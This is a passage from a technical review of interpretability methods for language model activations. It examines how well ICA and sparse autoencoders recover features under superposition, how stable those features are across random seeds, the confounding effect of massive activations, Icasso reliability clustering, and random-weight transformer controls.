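A short calculation shows what this would do to the features ICA can still find. Suppose a state is a sum of $n$ independent features in $d$ dimensions. Let $f_i$ be the share of variance that feature $i$ supplies in the linear reading that isolates it best. If $\phi_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled so that its activation has unit variance, and $C = \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$ is the covariance of the states, then $f_i = \phi_i^\top C^{-1} \phi_i$. Adding up the shares of all the features gives

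$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = \mathrm{tr}\Big(C^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big) = \mathrm{tr}(I) = d .$$

For $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, the average share of a reading that comes from its own feature is therefore $d/n$. If the feature directions are linearly independent, which requires no more features than dimensions, every share is 1 and ICA can in principle isolate every feature. Gemma has 2,304 dimensions, so with 16,384 features the average share is 0.14, and the rest is interference from other features.

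Interference that is close to Gaussian multiplies the feature's excess kurtosis by $f_i^2$. At the average share, the excess kurtosis of a feature active on one token in 1,000 falls from 995 to about 20, which would still stand out clearly. For a feature active on more than about one token in 66, it falls below 1.2, and Liu and Han's annotators rarely found a reliable label below that level. ICA could therefore find some rare features even under heavy superposition, though with noisy scores, so its success in finding interpretable components is not evidence against superposition.

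The objection is much stronger for coverage. In this example, at least 14,080 of the 16,384 features would have no component of their own. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues report that SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as high on interpretability as larger ones but reconstructed the activations less accurately. A feature can therefore be easy to interpret even when its dictionary is far from complete.

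Liu and Han accept this limit. They propose ICA as a quick first look to help analysts decide which layers deserve a larger dictionary, and they suggest trying overcomplete versions of ICA later. The benchmark results support this use, since a few components can often predict a broad concept such as a news category. But Liu and Han haven't shown that the layers with interesting ICA components are also the ones where an SAE finds the most. If no component for a concept appears at some layer, the model may still represent the concept there, either as a feature that didn't get its own component or as a combination of several components.

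## Whether repeated fits recover the same features

A direction that appears in one fit but not in another with a different random seed is weak evidence about the model. A person may still find a label for it, and removing it may still change the model's predictions, but the fit produced that direction rather than another partly by chance. Researchers have tested whether features recur across seeds more thoroughly for SAEs than for ICA.

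### SAEs trained twice on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the initial weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

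Two SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. On the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42%. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more seeds were added, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs. MLP outputs are part of the layer update, so these results are directly relevant to decomposing updates.

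The 0.7 threshold is far above chance, but it is a lenient test of sameness because directions 45 degrees apart meet it. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the basic penalty on activation size than for Top-k SAEs.

Latents that recurred across seeds were easier to interpret on average, but some latents with good labels did not recur. One latent, labeled as responding to articles and other common words in legal language, had a detection score of 0.91. The latent matched to it in the second SAE responded to punctuation and connecting words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.27.

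Paulo and Belrose also learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Some of the agreement that Balagansky and colleagues found when they matched latents across Gemma's layers may therefore come from the shared seed. The same could happen with ICA if every layer's fit started from the same rotation.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable latents, those that fail to recur across runs, lie mostly in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, so they are not necessarily noise. For example, one run might return the four coordinate axes of a four-dimensional space, and another might return $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, $\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 in absolute value, so no direction counts as shared,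 but both sets span the same space. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while individual unstable ones had little effect.

### When the most important latents are the least stable

Delisle and Tan (2026) found a major exception in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run.

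The cause is massive activations, very large values at a few token positions, which also make ICA difficult to fit to raw states. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, they put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. A Top-k SAE can rebuild that component in many ways. Suppose it has to produce $(10, 0)$. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 10 is enough. Two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with activation 8.33, also work because their second coordinates cancel. Removing one of the two leaves $(5, 6.67)$ or $(5, -6.67)$, a large error in the second coordinate, which should be 0. Such latents therefore look very important, although another seed would produce different ones.

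The total activation is 10 in the first solution and 16.7 in the second, so a penalty on activation size favours the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. In principle, ICA is less prone to this kind of instability because whitening removes the dominant variance and a complete basis gives each vector only one possible set of scores.

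Their main remedy, called a bypass, subtracts each state's projection onto the first principal component, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the projection back to the SAE's output. The table gives the percentage of latents whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another run. This criterion ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama 3 8B.

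| Model | Top 50: standard | Top 50: bypass | All latents: standard | All latents: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5 | 81.0 | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0 | 83.0 | 49.0 | 46.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 58.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0 | 95.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 84 | 56 | – |
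| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 94.5 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

The bypass made no clear difference to the top 50 latents in Gemma-2-9B, where the first principal component is less dominant. It also did not help at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where that component accounts for only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top latents already recurred. Across whole dictionaries, only Qwen improved substantially, while GPT-2 and all four Pythia models got slightly worse. The bypass therefore makes importance rankings much more reliable but leaves most of the seed dependence in place. Anyone with an existing SAE can get a similar benefit by excluding latents aligned with the first principal component from the ranking, which raised sharing among the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

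These SAEs were fitted to states. Early MLPs write the massive activations, which remain in later states, so the problem may be much smaller for the updates of middle layers.

### What can change between ICA fits

FastICA starts from a random rotation, so repeated fits may reach different local optima. The token sample also affects the result, especially for sources close to Gaussian. With a million rows in 768 dimensions, sampling noise adds a vector of length at most about 0.02 to the FastICA step. For the source that is zero on 95% of tokens, the step's signal has length 0.73, so the noise turns the estimated direction by less than 2 degrees. For a nearly Gaussian source with a signal of only 0.02, the same noise could turn the direction by about 45 degrees. With 10,000 rows, the noise is ten times as large. These figures treat tokens as independent, so the real variation is probably larger.

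The number of components can also differ between runs, because Liu and Han halve it when a layer fails to converge. If one run of a GPT-2 Small layer converges with 768 components and another only with 384, at least 384 components from the first run have no match in the second. The smaller fit is also restricted to the directions of largest variance, so its components may be different mixtures of the same features.

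Near-Gaussian directions should be the least repeatable. Musil and Mareček note that surplus components can contain only noise. In the earlier example with 500 non-Gaussian sources and 268 Gaussian dimensions, two runs could recover the same 500 sources but return unrelated directions for the other 268 dimensions.

The subspace spanned by those 268 directions would still recur, as with the unstable SAE latents. To check this, one can sum the squared cosines between each of the 268 whitened directions from one run and each of the 268 from the other, then divide by 268. The result is 1 if the subspaces are identical and about 0.35 if they are random. A high value would mean the analyst can treat the subspace as a property of the data but shouldn't label its individual directions.

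### Refitting and clustering with Icasso

Icasso, a procedure for testing the reliability of ICA, refits the model many times and groups similar components. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) applied it to word embeddings in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They ran ICA $m$ times and measured the similarity $\sigma_{ij}$ of each pair of components as the absolute correlation of their scores. Starting with every component in its own cluster, they repeatedly merged the two most similar clusters until a chosen number remained.

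Each cluster $C$ then gets a quality index, the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity to components outside it:

$$I_q(C) = \frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j \in C}\sigma_{ij} - \frac{1}{|C|\,|\bar C|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in \bar C}\sigma_{ij},$$

where $\bar C$ contains all the other components. Suppose a cluster has one component from each of ten runs. If any two of them have a similarity of 0.95, the average within the cluster is 0.955, because each component's similarity to itself also counts. With an average of 0.03 to outside components, the index is 0.925. If the components had a similarity of only 0.6 to one another, it would be 0.61.

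By this formula, a cluster with a single member scores 0.97, even though its component appeared in only one run. An analyst should therefore report how many runs each cluster covers along with its index.

To apply this to a layer's MLP output, an analyst would record the output on a large set of documents and fit ICA about ten times. The analyst would change only the seed to measure the effect of the starting rotation, and draw new documents for each fit to measure the effect of the sample. Attention outputs and states would need their own refits.

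The comparison itself takes little compute. If all fits use the same whitened data, the similarity of two components is simply $\lvert w_i \cdot w_j \rvert$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their rows of the rotation. If the samples differ, one can apply every reading map to the same held-out activations. With covariance matrix $C_x$ for those activations and reading rows $r_i$ and $r_j$,

$$\sigma_{ij} = \frac{\lvert r_i^\top C_x\, r_j\rvert}{\sqrt{(r_i^\top C_x\, r_i)(r_j^\top C_x\, r_j)}} .$$

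Ten full fits in GPT-2 Small produce 7,680 components, and their similarity matrix takes up about 236 megabytes. Ten fits take ten times as much compute as one, but based on the earlier estimates for Gemma, that could still be less than training one SAE requires.

Li and colleagues ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of three languages and formed 300 clusters per language. The repeatability index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. Well under half of the clusters in each language were highly repeatable by this measure, even though the embeddings give each word one fixed vector. The team also tried BERT, an older language model whose word vectors depend on context, but ICA did not converge, which they attributed mainly to a shortage of data.

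*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) also examined how stable its ICA fits were across random starting points. The data came from models that turn a whole text into one vector, and the main fits had only 32 components. In preliminary experiments, fits with more components gave no clear signal or failed to converge, which the team attributed to small and homogeneous datasets. Even perfect agreement between 32-component fits would be weak evidence about a fit with 768 components.

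No study seems to have measured either kind of stability for ICA on residual-stream states or layer updates. Liu and Han drew their token positions with a fixed random seed and judged each fit by whether it converged. They varied the sample size, but only to count how many layers converged. Their components could still be highly repeatable, especially those with high kurtosis.

### Convergence, agreement and truth

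A component has converged when it stops changing within one run, but another run may converge to a different one. Suppose a plane contains four equally sparse features, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. ICA can return only two components, which must be orthogonal after whitening. The pair at 0 and 90 degrees is as good as the pair at 45 and 135, so the starting rotation can determine which pair a run returns, and two runs can both converge without sharing a feature.

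In this example, each run finds two real features and misses the other two. Disagreement between runs can therefore be a sign of superposition, and an analyst could pool the distinct components to get a more complete set. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly pooled unique SAE latents from several seeds and got more stable dictionaries with the same explained variance. With the 0.7 threshold, however, an analyst would not detect the disagreement in this example, because each direction in one pair has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest neighbour in the other and would count as shared.

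Agreement between runs can also be misleading. In a small sample, a direction aligned with one unusual vector can look like an excellent component, and runs with any seed can recover it because that vector is always in the sample. Drawing new documents would reveal this problem. Rounding also creates false heavy tails when updates are computed by subtracting 16-bit states. New documents would not reveal this error, because the same coordinate would reappear in every sample.

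### Random transformers as a control

Even a repeatable, correctly measured component may reflect the text more than anything the model learned. One control is to apply the same method to a transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this with SAEs and reported the result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A high automated interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that a latent represents something the model learned in training.

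A transformer with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and its layers transform that vector in a fixed way. Such a model could therefore contain a direction that responds to the word *after*, has very high kurtosis and returns with every seed. Its MLPs also receive different inputs for different words, so their outputs could contain word detectors too. Many of the components that Liu and Han's annotators labelled respond mainly to a particular word, and these are the ones a random model could most easily reproduce.

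Components that depend on context are harder to explain this way, but it is still possible, because attention with random weights mixes in vectors from earlier positions, and a topic with a distinctive vocabulary could therefore leave a trace in the state. A useful control would be to fit ICA to the trained model and to a copy with random weights on the same documents, hide from the annotators which model each component came from, and compare how many components of each type they find in each model.
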